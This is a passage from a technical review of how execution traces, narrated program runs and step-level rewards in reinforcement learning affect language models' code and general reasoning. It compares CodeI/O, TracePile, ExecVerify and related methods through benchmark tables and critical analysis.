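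Information about a program's behavior may be more useful when the code is hard to read. In *Can LLMs Recover Program Semantics?*, Feng et al. (2025) asked models to restore deliberately obscured programs. Some prompts included results from symbolic execution, which analyzes a program using symbols in place of specific input values. With these results, a fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini improved from 86.1 to 94.7 on a measure of how well it preserved the behavior of programs with obscured arithmetic. Feng et al. conclude that models need training to interpret such information. But Codestral improved from 52.8 to 63.3 on programs with scrambled control flow without that training, so the benefit does not always depend on training.

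## Fine-tuning on narrated traces for general reasoning

In the matched test by Maimon and colleagues, narrated traces made models much better at predicting a program's output but no better at writing code. To look for benefits outside programming, other researchers fine-tune models on reasoning about program runs, then test them on mathematics, logic and science questions.

### CodeI/O: checking only the answers

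*CodeI/O* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) used program runs to set exercises and check answers, but not to supply the reasoning steps. The researchers started with about 810,000 Python files, mostly from a private code collection and a public set of educational code. The language model DeepSeek-V2.5 rewrote each file as a self-contained function. It also wrote a question describing the function's purpose and a small program to generate random inputs. The researchers ran the functions and dropped those that used randomness, took more than five seconds or handled large objects. This left 3.5 million exercises from about 455,000 files, split about equally between output prediction and input prediction.

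DeepSeek-V2.5 then worked through each exercise in ordinary language, without seeing a trace. About half of its answers were wrong, but Li and colleagues kept every response in the training data. In a second version of the dataset, CodeI/O++, the model received feedback on its wrong answers and tried again. The second attempt corrected roughly one in ten of them, and the training examples include both attempts and the feedback.

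Li and colleagues considered building the reasoning from traces but saw two problems. A program can't simply run backward from its output to its input, and text generated from a trace by a fixed template lacks the variety of ordinary reasoning. Having a language model narrate the trace largely avoids the second problem.

CodeI/O trained four base models on this data and then on 1.18 million general instruction examples. It trained control models on the instruction examples alone. The table shows average scores on 14 benchmarks. Its last two columns split the gain from CodeI/O between the three benchmarks that test output or input prediction and the other eleven, which cover subjects such as mathematics, science, logic and reading.

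| Base model | Instructions only | CodeI/O first | CodeI/O++ first | Gain, prediction benchmarks | Gain, other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 54.8 | 57.2 | 57.7 | 3.4 | 2.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.3 | 51.2 | 52.1 | 5.7 | 0.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite 16B | 51.6 | 53.6 | 53.5 | 5.7 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 59.5 | 60.9 | 61.5 | 3.1 | 0.9 |

Three of the four models gained only about one point outside code prediction. Qwen2.5-Coder gained more, improving from 70.7 to 76.4 on DROP, a set of numerical questions about passages, and from 38.7 to 44.3 on KORBench, which tests how well models apply unfamiliar rules. Its MATH score hardly changed.

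These gains are small, but other datasets did worse. Qwen2.5-Coder averaged 55.0 when it trained first on 3.5 million general questions from the web, 55.2 with the same number of math problems, and 54.8 with 7.7 million raw Python files, the same as the control. CodeI/O also led to higher averages than these datasets on the other three models.

Li and colleagues also tested whether training on wrong answers hurt performance. Removing them left 1.79 million examples and lowered Qwen2.5-Coder's average from 57.2 to 56.5. Training on a random sample of 1.59 million examples, including wrong answers, gave an average of 56.7, so filtering for correct answers had no advantage at a similar data size. But the filter also removes more of the harder exercises, because the teacher model fails those more often, and that loss could have offset a benefit from cleaner data. The filter checks only final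 answers, so the reasoning steps were unverified in both versions.

*CodeReasoner* later tested a 7-billion-parameter CodeI/O model on more detailed questions about program runs. The model got 60.4 percent of outputs right but only 48.5 percent of questions about intermediate states. Training on unchecked steps might explain the gap, although the questions about states may simply be harder.

### The same problems with and without traces

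Jung and colleagues tested what a trace adds to this kind of data. They took problems from the educational part of Li and colleagues' dataset, which covers topics such as logic puzzles and scientific computing. They ran each program under Snoop, a Python tracing tool, and discarded traces longer than 300 lines. They then had Qwen3-32B narrate the traces, instructing it to use the exact recorded values, write no code, and present the reasoning as if it had worked the problem out without a trace. This produced about 15,000 examples.

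For the comparison dataset, the same model worked through the programs without traces, and each response ended with a note on whether its answer was correct. This follows the CodeI/O method, but on a much smaller scale and with output prediction only. Two more datasets were used, one for training models to write the solution code and the other for training them to reproduce the raw Snoop trace. Jung and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on each dataset. Both models could already reason at length before answering, unlike the base models in the CodeI/O experiments.

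The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly. LiveBench is a benchmark that its developers regularly update with new questions, MATH500 is a set of 500 problems from MATH, and AGIEval draws on exams written for people.

| Model and benchmark | No training | Solution code | Raw traces | CodeI/O | Narrated traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, LiveBench code | 43.2 | 28.5 | 8.3 | 39.3 | 44.5 |
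| 4B, LiveBench math | 59.5 | 33.1 | 3.1 | 62.7 | 61.0 |
| 4B, LiveBench reasoning | 64.2 | 51.7 | 38.0 | 62.2 | 65.8 |
| 4B, MATH500 | 86.4 | 82.4 | 84.8 | 86.6 | 86.4 |
| 4B, BBH | 75.5 | 69.7 | 63.5 | 81.3 | 81.4 |
| 4B, AGIEval | 31.6 | 31.2 | 30.2 | 32.4 | 32.4 |
| 4B, GPQA | 36.3 | 33.9 | 27.0 | 33.9 | 38.1 |
| 4B, average | 56.7 | 47.2 | 36.4 | 56.9 | 58.5 |
| 8B, LiveBench code | 45.8 | 37.5 | 33.5 | 37.1 | 58.2 |
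| 8B, LiveBench math | 64.4 | 14.4 | 20.6 | 62.2 | 63.1 |
| 8B, LiveBench reasoning | 67.1 | 50.4 | 22.8 | 69.8 | 69.2 |
| 8B, MATH500 | 88.0 | 86.6 | 86.0 | 87.6 | 88.8 |
| 8B, BBH | 74.4 | 63.9 | 64.5 | 77.0 | 78.6 |
| 8B, AGIEval | 31.5 | 32.1 | 31.2 | 32.0 | 31.9 |
| 8B, GPQA | 36.3 | 35.2 | 33.7 | 39.5 | 40.8 |
| 8B, average | 58.2 | 45.7 | 41.7 | 57.8 | 61.5 |

With the 4B model, narrated traces beat CodeI/O by 1.6 points on average. The lead comes from LiveBench code (5.2 points), GPQA (4.2) and LiveBench reasoning (3.6). Narrated traces lose by 1.7 points on LiveBench math, and the two methods are within 0.2 points of each other on each of the other three tests. Some of these differences could be due to chance. The main GPQA set has 448 questions, so a single score near 36 percent has a standard error of about 2.3 points.

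On LiveBench code, much of the lead of narrated traces over CodeI/O comes from CodeI/O lowering the 4B model's score by 3.9 points. Narrated traces raised it by 1.3. Jung and colleagues suggest that the teacher model reasons in a style suited to mathematics, which may have hurt the student elsewhere. But the same teacher also narrated the traces, so that style can't be the whole explanation.

The 8B model's average lead over CodeI/O is larger, at 3.7 points, but most of it comes from LiveBench code, where the model scored 58.2 percent with narrated traces and 37.1 percent with CodeI/O. Without that benchmark, the lead shrinks to 0.7 points. Narrated traces still raise the average of the other six benchmarks by about 1.9 points for the 4B model and 1.8 for the 8B model, compared with no training.

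In o3's ratings, the steps were correct in 91.5 percent of narrated traces and 73.0 percent of unaided chains. Qwen3-32B, given the known answers, also rated the final answer correct more often in narrated traces (98.3 percent) than in unaided chains (87.3 percent). If every unaided chain with a wrong answer also had a wrong step, those chains would make up almost half of the unaided chains with faulty steps. Jung and colleagues did not train a model on only the unaided chains with correct answers, so their comparison can't separate the effect of better steps from the effect of better answers.

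Some faulty steps also look harmless. In one published example, the unaided chain lists the rearrangements of "hrf" and writes "rhn" instead of "rhf". The next list and the final answer both contain the correct string.

Models trained on narrated traces also wrote shorter answers. The next table gives the lengths on LiveBench, where Jung and colleagues cut off answers at 16,382 tokens.

| Training data | 4B, average tokens | 4B, answers cut off | 8B, average tokens | 8B, answers cut off |
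|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8,804 | 123 | 9,030 | 116 |
| CodeI/O | 7,684 | 91 | 7,362 | 83 |
| Narrated traces | 7,068 | 72 | 6,289 | 54 |

Jung and colleagues attribute the change to less repetition and overthinking. The change may also have raised the scores directly, since a model that reaches the limit usually hasn't given its final answer yet. But shorter answers can't fully explain the higher scores, because CodeI/O also reduced the number of answers cut off, yet it barely changed the 4B model's average and slightly lowered the 8B model's.

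### Why raw traces did harm

Raw traces were the only reasoning data in this experiment with every step guaranteed correct, yet training on them gave the lowest averages, about 20 points below the original for the 4B model and more than 16 below for the 8B model. Correct steps are evidently not enough to make good training data for general reasoning.

Jung and colleagues blame the format of raw traces, which looks very different from the explanations a model normally writes. Training on it may make the model forget how to handle other tasks. Their scores suggest that the models kept their knowledge of mathematics but lost some habits of answering. After training on raw traces, the 4B model scored 3.1 percent on LiveBench math, but it could still solve difficult problems, getting 84.8 percent of MATH500 right, only 1.6 points less than before. On LiveBench, it may have stopped stating answers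 in the required form, or started writing trace-like text instead of solving the problem. This is a guess, because Jung and colleagues did not analyze the failed answers.

Training on solution code lowered the 8B model's LiveBench math score to 14.4 percent, even further than training on raw traces did. Neither dataset contains ordinary-language explanations of how to reach an answer.

The damage also depends on how much of the training data is raw traces. When Armengol-Estapé and colleagues mixed 5 or 10 percent trace data into ordinary coding instructions, GSM8K scores changed by no more than 1.3 points. Jung and colleagues trained only on traces, with no later general training that might have restored the model's usual way of answering.

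Li and colleagues included such a later stage, and their results point in the same direction without the collapse. Qwen2.5-Coder averaged 56.8 when trained to answer each question with reasoning in ordinary language, and 54.9, about the same as the control, when trained to answer with the program's code. Both versions started from the same questions, so the explanations seem to have made the difference.

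### TracePile

Chen and colleagues built TracePile, a much larger dataset of narrated program runs. They call its text a "Chain of Execution", an explanation in ordinary language that follows a program's steps. The dataset has 2.6 million examples and, by their count, 19 billion tokens, although their counts for its three parts add up to 18 billion.

| Part of TracePile | Examples | Source |
|---|---|---|
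| Contest programs | 480,782 | Solutions submitted to the contest site Codeforces |
| Classical algorithms | 949,088 | 30 textbook methods, such as sorting and searching a network |
| Mathematics | 1,170,836 | Math problems paired with programs that solve them |

To filter out easy math problems, the researchers had Llama 3 8B attempt each problem three times and dropped those it always got right. They then added variety by having Qwen2.5-72B rewrite programs, for example by replacing a recursive function with a loop. It also wrote questions about intermediate states, such as how a list changes during a run.

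The same model wrote the narrations, with two human-written examples in its prompt and five attempts at each problem. The researchers checked narrations of algorithms against recorded states, as described earlier. For math problems, which make up the largest part of the dataset, they compared only the final result, so the steps in those narrations were checked least strictly.

At least one faulty example seems to have been published anyway. In a program that pairs up members of a network, someone has replaced the members' numbers with names. The main loop now has to count up to "Bob Smith", which would stop Python with an error. The narration goes through the names as if the loop worked, so it is a plausible account of the algorithm but not of any run of the code shown.

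Chen and colleagues trained four base models in three ways:

- Continued pretraining: the model trains on TracePile, and the researchers test it right away.
- Continued pretraining, then instructions: the model trains on TracePile in the same way, then on Tulu 3, a public set of general instructions.
- Two-stage fine-tuning: the researchers fine-tune the model on TracePile, then on Tulu 3.

The control for continued pretraining is the base model with no further training. For the other two setups, the control is a model trained only on Tulu 3. The table gives average scores on nine math benchmarks for continued pretraining and eleven for the other two setups.

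| Base model | Continued pretraining | Continued pretraining, then instructions | Two-stage fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 54.8 to 63.4 | 55.3 to 59.5 | 55.3 to 61.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.4 to 64.8 | 60.0 to 63.4 | 60.0 to 62.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 72.9 to 76.4 | 72.6 to 74.9 | 72.6 to 74.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.6 to 78.8 | 73.6 to 74.3 | 73.6 to 75.4 |

Every average rose, but models with higher starting scores gained less. Continued pretraining added 8.6 points to Llama 3's average but only 1.2 to Qwen2.5's. Even that small gain depends on a set of SAT math questions, where Qwen2.5 improved from 80.0 to 93.8 percent. Most scores on this set are multiples of 1/32, so it probably has only 32 questions. Without this set, continued pretraining lowered Qwen2.5's average from 77.3 to 77.0. Its score on MATH, a much larger benchmark, dropped from 50.9 to 44.8.

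The loss on MATH did not appear after two-stage fine-tuning, where Qwen2.5 scored 51.5 with TracePile and 49.6 without it. The SAT questions also inflate Llama 3's average gain in that setup. Its SAT score rose from 40.6 to 75.0, which accounts for about half of its 6.4-point average gain across eleven benchmarks.

The largest reported gains came from continued pretraining, but many of them probably reflect better instruction-following rather than better reasoning. Chen and colleagues observed that base models often fail to follow a question's instructions. On RuleTaker, a test of deduction from written rules, TracePile raised Llama 3's score from 2.8 to 42.4. But instruction training alone raised it to 60.4, and training on TracePile first added only 5.8 points to that. On GraphWiz, a set of problems about networks, TracePile raised the base model's score from 4.5 to 46.0, but with two-stage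 fine-tuning it lowered the score from 44.0 to 39.6.

The paper reports some of its results inconsistently. Llama 3's average math gain from TracePile is 9.2 points in the published abstract, 8.4 in the main text, and 8.6 when calculated from the table's averages. For one set of arithmetic puzzles, the gain is 11.6 points in the text and 10.0 in the table. These differences are too small to change the overall pattern.

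### Which parts of TracePile helped

Chen and colleagues repeated the two-stage experiment on Llama 3.1 with parts of the dataset removed. The first row of the table is the average of the control's scores from their main experiment.

| Data before instruction training | Math | Code | Logic | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0 | 20.6 | 37.6 | 30.4 |
| All of TracePile | 62.4 | 30.6 | 38.9 | 40.3 |
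| Without mathematics | 60.6 | 26.2 | 38.4 | 40.6 |
| Without classical algorithms | 61.5 | 23.1 | 38.0 | 33.2 |
| Without contest programs | 62.0 | 24.9 | 37.8 | 35.0 |
| Without rewritten code or added questions | 61.8 | 27.6 | 38.0 | 37.2 |

Training on the full dataset raised the math average by 2.4 points. Without the math examples, the gain was 0.6 points, even though the model still trained on about 1.4 million narrations of algorithms and contest programs. Most of the math improvement therefore depended on the math examples.

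The benefit spread across different kinds of programming tasks. Removing the math examples lowered the code average by 4.4 points, and removing the contest programs lowered the algorithm average by 5.3 points. Each removal also shrank the training set, which may explain part of the drop. The researchers did not train a model on narrations that had failed their checks, so it is unclear how much the checks contributed.

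Performance rose in all four areas as the researchers increased the dataset from 50,000 examples to its full size. They then expanded it to 4.3 million by sampling more narrations and filtering them for quality. After that, only mathematics scores kept improving, while the others leveled off or fell slightly. Chen and colleagues suggest this may be because the filtering skewed the mix of examples.

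### Comparing TracePile with other data

Chen and colleagues also compared TracePile with other datasets, using Qwen2.5-Coder and two-stage fine-tuning. They labeled the output-prediction column LiveCodeBench. In Zebra Logic puzzles, the solver uses a list of clues to match people with attributes.

| First-stage data | GSM8K | MATH | Output prediction | Zebra Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.3 | 45.0 | 29.8 | 9.2 |
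| Math solutions written as code | 80.1 | 46.1 | 19.4 | 5.6 |
| Math solutions in ordinary language | 82.1 | 51.1 | 17.4 | 6.6 |
| General questions from the web | 81.3 | 49.0 | 18.8 | 9.1 |
| CodeI/O | 79.3 | 39.8 | 17.6 | 8.6 |
| TracePile | 80.8 | 50.8 | 35.5 | 10.8 |

Models fine-tuned on ordinary worked math solutions did slightly better on GSM8K and MATH than models fine-tuned on TracePile. Narrated program runs therefore had no advantage in this comparison for training a model mainly to solve math problems, and worked solutions are easier to produce.

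The comparison behind TracePile's very large apparent lead over CodeI/O in output prediction is probably invalid. All four CodeI/O scores in the table are identical to results Li and colleagues published from their own experiment with Tulu 3. In their paper, CodeI/O's 17.6 is a score on a different benchmark, LeetCode-O. That benchmark gives the model a problem description without any code, and it counts a problem as solved only if every output is right in both English and Chinese. The scores for the other three rival datasets fall in the same low range, so they may have the same problem.

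The mix-up also makes CodeI/O look harmful to mathematics, because its MATH score in the table is 5.2 points below the control. Li and colleagues' own control scored 38.3, so CodeI/O raised the score by 1.5 points in their experiment. The comparison between TracePile and no first-stage data doesn't have this problem and shows a gain of 5.7 points in output prediction.

### Near and far transfer

How well the benefits transfer to a new task depends partly on how closely it resembles following a program. Transfer is near when the new task uses much the same operations as the training data, and far when the two share little beyond the need to reason.

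TracePile's clearest near-transfer result comes from a BBH task about tracking shuffled objects. Suppose that Alice has a red ball, Bob a blue one and Claire a green one. Alice and Bob swap, then Bob and Claire swap. To find out who has the red ball, the solver has to update three values twice, just as a program would:

```
start              Alice=red   Bob=blue   Claire=green
Alice, Bob swap    Alice=blue  Bob=red    Claire=green
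Bob, Claire swap   Alice=blue  Bob=green  Claire=red
```

On these problems, Qwen2.5 improved from 68.4 to 87.6 percent after two-stage fine-tuning. The problems contain no code, so the model had evidently learned to track states described in ordinary language. Chen and colleagues also reported gains of 5.2 to 10 points on three other BBH tasks, covering arithmetic, ordering objects from clues, and working out who is telling the truth. They chose all four tasks because they expected TracePile to help with them, so the results are weak evidence about performance on BBH as a whole.

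Jung and colleagues tested BBH more broadly. Narrated traces raised the 4B model's score from 75.5 to 81.4, and CodeI/O raised it to 81.3. For the 8B model, narrated traces added 4.2 points and CodeI/O added 2.6. Practice working through programs seems to help with these puzzles, but CodeI/O provided most of that benefit without traces.

Even tasks close to the training data can remain difficult. In *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?*, Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2026) tested models on four methods of compressing text. Some tasks required the model to follow the given code, and others required it to work out the reverse procedure. Fine-tuning on execution traces brought only modest improvements. Models often succeeded in each direction separately but failed to recover the original text after compressing and then decompressing it. They had trouble even with run-length encoding, which just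 replaces repeated characters with a count, so that "aaab" becomes three a's and one b.

Evidence for far transfer is weaker. GPQA is a good test of this because its science questions have little in common with tracing a program. In Jung and colleagues' experiment, narrated traces raised GPQA scores by 1.8 points for the 4B model and 4.5 for the 8B model. CodeI/O raised the 8B model's score by 3.2 points, so the traces themselves added at most 1.3 points for that model. In the main experiments by Li and colleagues, CodeI/O raised GPQA scores by between 0 and 2.9 points, depending on the base model. The gain was 3.2 points for Qwen2.5-Coder when they used Tulu 3 for its later instruction training.

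TracePile's results on unfamiliar logic problems are mixed. After two-stage fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-Coder gained 4.8 points on KORBench, while Llama 3.1 lost 2.3 and the other two models barely changed. Zebra Logic scores rose by 1.3 to 2.8 points for three models and fell by 0.6 for Qwen2.5. These gains may be evidence of broader reasoning ability, but they are much smaller than the 19-point gain on shuffled objects.

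### Learning from the trace or from the teacher

In all three projects, a large model wrote the training text for smaller ones. A smaller model might improve because it learned to follow program states, or just because it copied the large model's way of explaining problems. Neither Li and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues can fully separate these effects, but some of their comparisons help distinguish them.

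Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-V2.5 write new answers to the 3.5 million web questions, so that this dataset and CodeI/O had the same teacher. Both Qwen2.5-Coder and Llama 3.1 did better when trained on the new answers than on the old ones, which is evidence that the teacher matters. But training on CodeI/O still gave better results, so the choice of exercises must have mattered too.

Chen and colleagues have no similar control. They could have tested the effect of the execution steps directly by having Qwen2.5-72B solve TracePile's problems in its own way, without code, and training a student on those solutions. Instead, they compare TracePile with datasets that have different teachers, different problems or both, so its gains combine the effects of the teacher, the problems and the execution steps.

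Jung and colleagues' experiment best isolates the effect of the trace, because the teacher and source problems are the same in both conditions. The teacher's unaided chains changed the students' averages by only 0.2 and -0.4 points, while its narrated traces raised them by 1.8 and 3.3. Supplying the trace apparently made the teacher's text more useful, but the prompts also differed, more of the narrated answers were correct, and only the CodeI/O examples ended with a note on correctness. The experiment doesn't include narrations that differ only in whether their intermediate values are right.

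The form of the questions may also matter. *The Imitation Game* argues that models can recognize contest-style problems and recall memorized code instead of reasoning, so it hides the programs inside ordinary word problems.

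## Reinforcement learning with rewards taken from program states

In the fine-tuning studies above, a small model learned to copy a larger model's reasoning. Reinforcement learning instead scores the small model's own attempts. Some researchers reward only the answer, while others also reward correct intermediate program states. Comparing the two approaches is a fairly direct test of whether correct steps matter.

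### How GRPO turns rewards into training

Most of these studies use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model answers each question several times, and a program gives each answer a reward. GRPO then compares each answer with the others in its group:

```
advantage = (reward - group's mean reward) / group's standard deviation
```

The standard deviation measures how spread out the rewards are. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. In the basic version, every word of an answer gets the same advantage, even words in the wrong steps of a good answer.

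Suppose a model works through `best_run` four times for the list [3, -5, 4, 2], writing the state after each number, and gets the final answer wrong each time. An outcome reward gives all four answers 0. None is better than the mean, so the model learns nothing. But if the four answers have 1, 2, 2 and 3 of the four states right, a step reward can tell them apart:

```
outcome reward   0      0     0     0
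advantage        0      0     0     0

step reward      0.25   0.5   0.5   0.75
advantage       -1.41   0     0     1.41
```

The step rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.177. Training now favors the response with the most correct states, even though its final answer is wrong. With an outcome reward, the model also learns nothing when all its responses are right, so researchers look for exercises that it gets right only some of the time.

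### Rewarding only the answer

*CodeReasoner* applies an outcome reward to output and input prediction. The researchers first examined 50 programs whose outputs a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had predicted wrongly. In 47 cases, the model had understood the code but made a mistake while tracing its execution. They then had a larger model, QwQ-32B, write short programs that exercise Python's built-in methods.

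They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on 17,332 of the larger model's chains, then trained it with GRPO on 18,796 more exercises, sampling five answers to each. Correct answers earned 2 points, while wrong answers and those longer than 4,096 tokens earned 0. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after each stage. The last two columns come from REval, a benchmark of questions about program runs. "State" questions ask for a variable's value and type after a given line, and "path" questions ask which line runs next.

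| Training | CRUXEval, output | CRUXEval, input | REval, state | REval, path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0 | 66.0 | 51.7 | 49.7 |
| Fine-tuning only | 75.1 | 45.6 | 63.7 | 47.3 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 65.5 | 68.0 | 53.9 | 52.3 |
| Both | 85.6 | 86.3 | 67.2 | 51.4 |

The two stages worked much better together than separately. Fine-tuning alone lowered the input score by 20 points, because the model often repeated itself or failed to settle on an answer. During reinforcement learning, the share of answers that exceeded the length limit fell from about 35 percent to about 5 percent, so some of the improvement came from learning to finish within the limit. The outcome reward hardly changed the model's ability to predict which line runs next.

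*Absolute Zero* (Zhao et al., 2025) uses no prepared set of exercises. One model both proposes and solves them, and an interpreter checks the proposed programs for validity and the answers for correctness. The three kinds of exercise are predicting an output, finding an input, and writing a program that fits given examples. The model gets a higher reward for proposing exercises that are solvable but not trivial.

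This training raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average mathematics score by 15.2 points without using any math problems. TracePile's largest average gain in mathematics was less than 10 points. As with TracePile, some of the gain over the base model may reflect better instruction-following. The reward in *Absolute Zero* depends on answers, not states, so the gain isn't evidence that correct steps improve mathematics scores.

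### Three ways to reward the steps

Three methods from 2026 score the program's states as well as the answer, to catch correct answers reached through faulty reasoning. In their main experiments, all three fine-tune Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on a larger model's reasoning and then apply GRPO.

In ExecVerify, Tang and colleagues ask the model questions about the run along with its output. Whenever a variable changes, a program generates a question about its new value and type. It also asks which line runs next after an `if`, `while` or `for`, and whenever execution jumps back to an earlier line. For `best_run`, one question could be the value and type of `run` after line 5 runs for the second time. The answer is 0, an integer. The model answers up to ten randomly chosen questions per program, and its reward is:

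```
reward = 2 × [(1 - α) × (1 if the output is right, else 0)
              + α × share of questions right]
```

Tang and colleagues set α to 0.5, so the output counts as much as all the questions together. Values of 0.25 and 0.75 gave almost the same results. They kept a plain outcome reward for input prediction. They used 30,000 exercises for fine-tuning and another 30,000 for reinforcement learning, split equally between the two directions. During reinforcement learning, they sampled eight answers to each exercise.

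*StepCodeReasoner* uses programs from *CodeReasoner*, with print statements that GPT-4o inserted. The model reasons about each print statement in turn, predicts what it will print, and finally gives its answer. For input prediction, it has to commit to an input first. Each printed value gets its own advantage instead of sharing one with the whole answer:

```
advantage of a value = group advantage for that value
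                       + 0.3 × (1 if right, else 0)
                             × (1 + share of later values right)
```

The group advantage compares the model's attempts at the same print statement. The second part gives a correct value extra credit if the later values are also right, on the assumption that it helped the model reach them, which isn't always true. In the paper's example, a function transforms five separate pieces of text and then joins them, so getting the first one right doesn't help with the second. The final answer has its own group advantage.

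Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning*, object that ExecVerify scores each question separately. A model that answers one of five questions wrongly but gets the output right still earns 1.8 points out of 2, even if its answers contradict each other. In their method, CodeThinker, the model divides the program into blocks and writes out all the variables after each one. The first mistake ends the credit:

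```
step score = 2 × weight of blocks before the first mistake
               / total weight of all blocks
reward     = step score, plus 2 if every block and the output are right
```

Blocks with more branches and loops have higher weights. `best_run` has four blocks: the function's first line, the two assignments, the loop and the return. The loop has a weight of 2 and the others have a weight of 1. A model that gives the wrong value of `best` after the loop scores 2 × 2/5, or 0.8, even if it then answers 6. A fully correct response scores 4.

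Qin and colleagues trained on 9,142 exercises built from 651 functions on the contest site LeetCode, using half for fine-tuning and half for reinforcement learning. They sampled eight answers to each exercise, four of them with a guided search that scores unfinished answers after each block and continues only from the best ones.

### What the step rewards add

Tang and colleagues compared outcome and step rewards using the same fine-tuned model and number of exercises. The last two rows show versions that answered both kinds of question but were rewarded for only one.

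| Training | CRUXEval, output | CRUXEval, input | LiveCodeBench, output | REval, coverage | REval, state | REval, path | REval, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 | 78.6 | 51.7 | 49.7 | 60.3 |
| Outcome reward, no fine-tuning | 74.9 | 76.5 | 72.2 | 83.2 | 65.1 | 50.4 | 77.3 |
| Fine-tuning, outcome reward | 83.5 | 84.3 | 81.0 | 84.4 | 67.2 | 51.4 | 82.3 |
| Fine-tuning, step reward | 85.6 | 81.0 | 82.3 | 85.8 | 74.5 | 73.0 | 83.2 |
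| Only next-line questions scored | 84.1 | 82.6 | 80.9 | 86.0 | 68.8 | 74.7 | 82.5 |
| Only variable questions scored | 84.9 | 82.1 | 82.3 | 84.9 | 75.7 | 54.6 | 82.1 |

The step reward raised the average score on the seven tests from 76.3 to 80.8. About 70 percent of that gain came from path questions and another 23 percent from state questions, the two kinds the model had been trained on. The other five scores rose by only 0.5 points on average, and input prediction fell by 3.3 points.

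The last two rows are good evidence that the reward itself matters. Both versions answered next-line questions during training, but the path score was 74.7 with a reward for those answers and only 54.6 without one.

*StepCodeReasoner* reports a similar comparison between its full method, which uses different prompts for output and input prediction, and a version that uses the same prompt for both.

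| Training | CRUXEval, output | CRUXEval, input | LiveCodeBench, output | LiveCodeBench, input | REval, state | REval, path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 77.0 | 75.0 | 73.0 | 70.0 | 58.2 | 42.1 |
| With outcome reward | 88.0 | 86.5 | 84.5 | 81.0 | 69.1 | 53.2 |
| With step reward, shared prompt | 90.0 | 88.8 | 86.0 | 82.5 | 81.8 | 62.5 |
| With step reward, separate prompts | 91.6 | 90.5 | 88.4 | 84.5 | 82.3 | 63.1 |

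Here, too, the step reward helped most with questions about states and paths. It added about 2 points to output and input prediction with a shared prompt, and almost 4 with separate prompts. The paper doesn't specify which prompts the outcome-reward version used, so 2 points is the safer estimate. Elsewhere, the paper gives the outcome-reward version's CRUXEval output score as 84.5 instead of 88.0, which would make the gain larger.

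The *StepCodeReasoner* model also needs the print statements at test time. Without them, its CRUXEval average dropped from 91.1 to 84.8, slightly below the 86.0 that *CodeReasoner* achieved with an outcome reward, and it scored 77.0 on LiveCodeBench, compared with 77.7 for *CodeReasoner*. As in the scratchpad experiments by Nye and colleagues, most of the benefit came from writing out the states while answering.

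Qin and colleagues found the smallest effect. Without the guided search, their model's average output prediction score on CRUXEval, LiveCodeBench and REval was 81.5 with the full reward and 80.6 without the step score. Removing only the rule that a mistake ends all later credit lowered the average by 0.2 points. These differences are small enough to be noise, since the researchers repeated the tests five times but don't report repeating the training. The guided search, which also depends on the step scores, added 1.1 points.

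They also retrained the earlier methods on their own data. CodeReasoner's outcome reward beat ExecVerify's step reward on all five base models, by 0.8 to 17.6 points. The main 7-billion-parameter model averaged 79.2 with CodeReasoner's reward and 77.4 with ExecVerify's. This seems to contradict Tang and colleagues' findings, but the comparison covers only output prediction, where their gains were 1 to 2 points. A format mismatch may also have hurt ExecVerify, whose models were trained to answer lists of questions but tested in a format that asks for a single answer.

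### How a step reward can mislead

A step reward checks only some of the states. Consider the faulty `best_run` chain from earlier, which resets `best` to 0 at the second number but then recovers and gives the right answer. All three step rewards would give this chain full marks:

- ExecVerify asks about a variable only when its value changes, and `best` should stay at 3 at the second number.
- *StepCodeReasoner* forbids print statements inside loops, to keep the traces short.
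- CodeThinker treats the loop as one block and checks the variables only after it ends.

Checking every pass through a loop would catch this mistake, but it would also penalize valid shortcuts. In one of Qin and colleagues' examples, a loop adds up the whole numbers from 0 to 999. A model can use the formula for such sums to get 499,500 directly. CodeThinker accepts this because the value after the loop is right, while a reward for each of the thousand intermediate totals would favor working through every pass.

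The problem is more serious when the model uses an entirely different method. A model could find the answer to `best_run` by comparing the sums of all ten stretches of [3, -5, 4, 2]. This method is sound, but CodeThinker would give it 0 points because it doesn't follow the program's blocks. That scoring is more reasonable for teaching a model to execute code than for teaching it to solve problems.

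Input prediction has a similar difficulty. The *StepCodeReasoner* formula compares the model's states with those of one recorded run. If the recorded input is [3, -5, 4, 2], a model could correctly propose [6, -1], for which the program also returns 6. The final value of `run` would then be 5 instead of 6. The paper doesn't mention rerunning the program on the model's input. Without a rerun, the model loses credit even if it traces that input accurately.

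Many questions about states are also easy. For `best_run` and this list, ExecVerify's rules generate 22 possible questions, of which 15 need no arithmetic. Nine are about which line runs next, four are about which number the loop has reached, and two are about the starting zeros. A random set of ten would include about seven of those 15. If every sampled answer gets them right, their contribution cancels out when GRPO subtracts the mean. But they still make up most of the step score, so each harder question has little effect on it.

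GRPO can also penalize a trivial mistake as heavily as a wrong output. Suppose that all eight sampled answers predict the right output, but seven answer all ten questions correctly and one misses an easy question. Dividing by the small standard deviation gives that one answer an advantage of about -2.65. It would get the same advantage under an outcome reward if it were the only one of the eight with the wrong output.

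None of the three methods scores the explanations between the states, so a model can earn credit for values it guessed. A true-or-false variable is easy to guess, and the model can copy an unchanged variable from the previous state. The final answer also may not follow from the states. In one *StepCodeReasoner* example, the model gets three of six printed values wrong, including the value the function is about to return. It still gives the correct answer and earns 1.48 out of 2 points.

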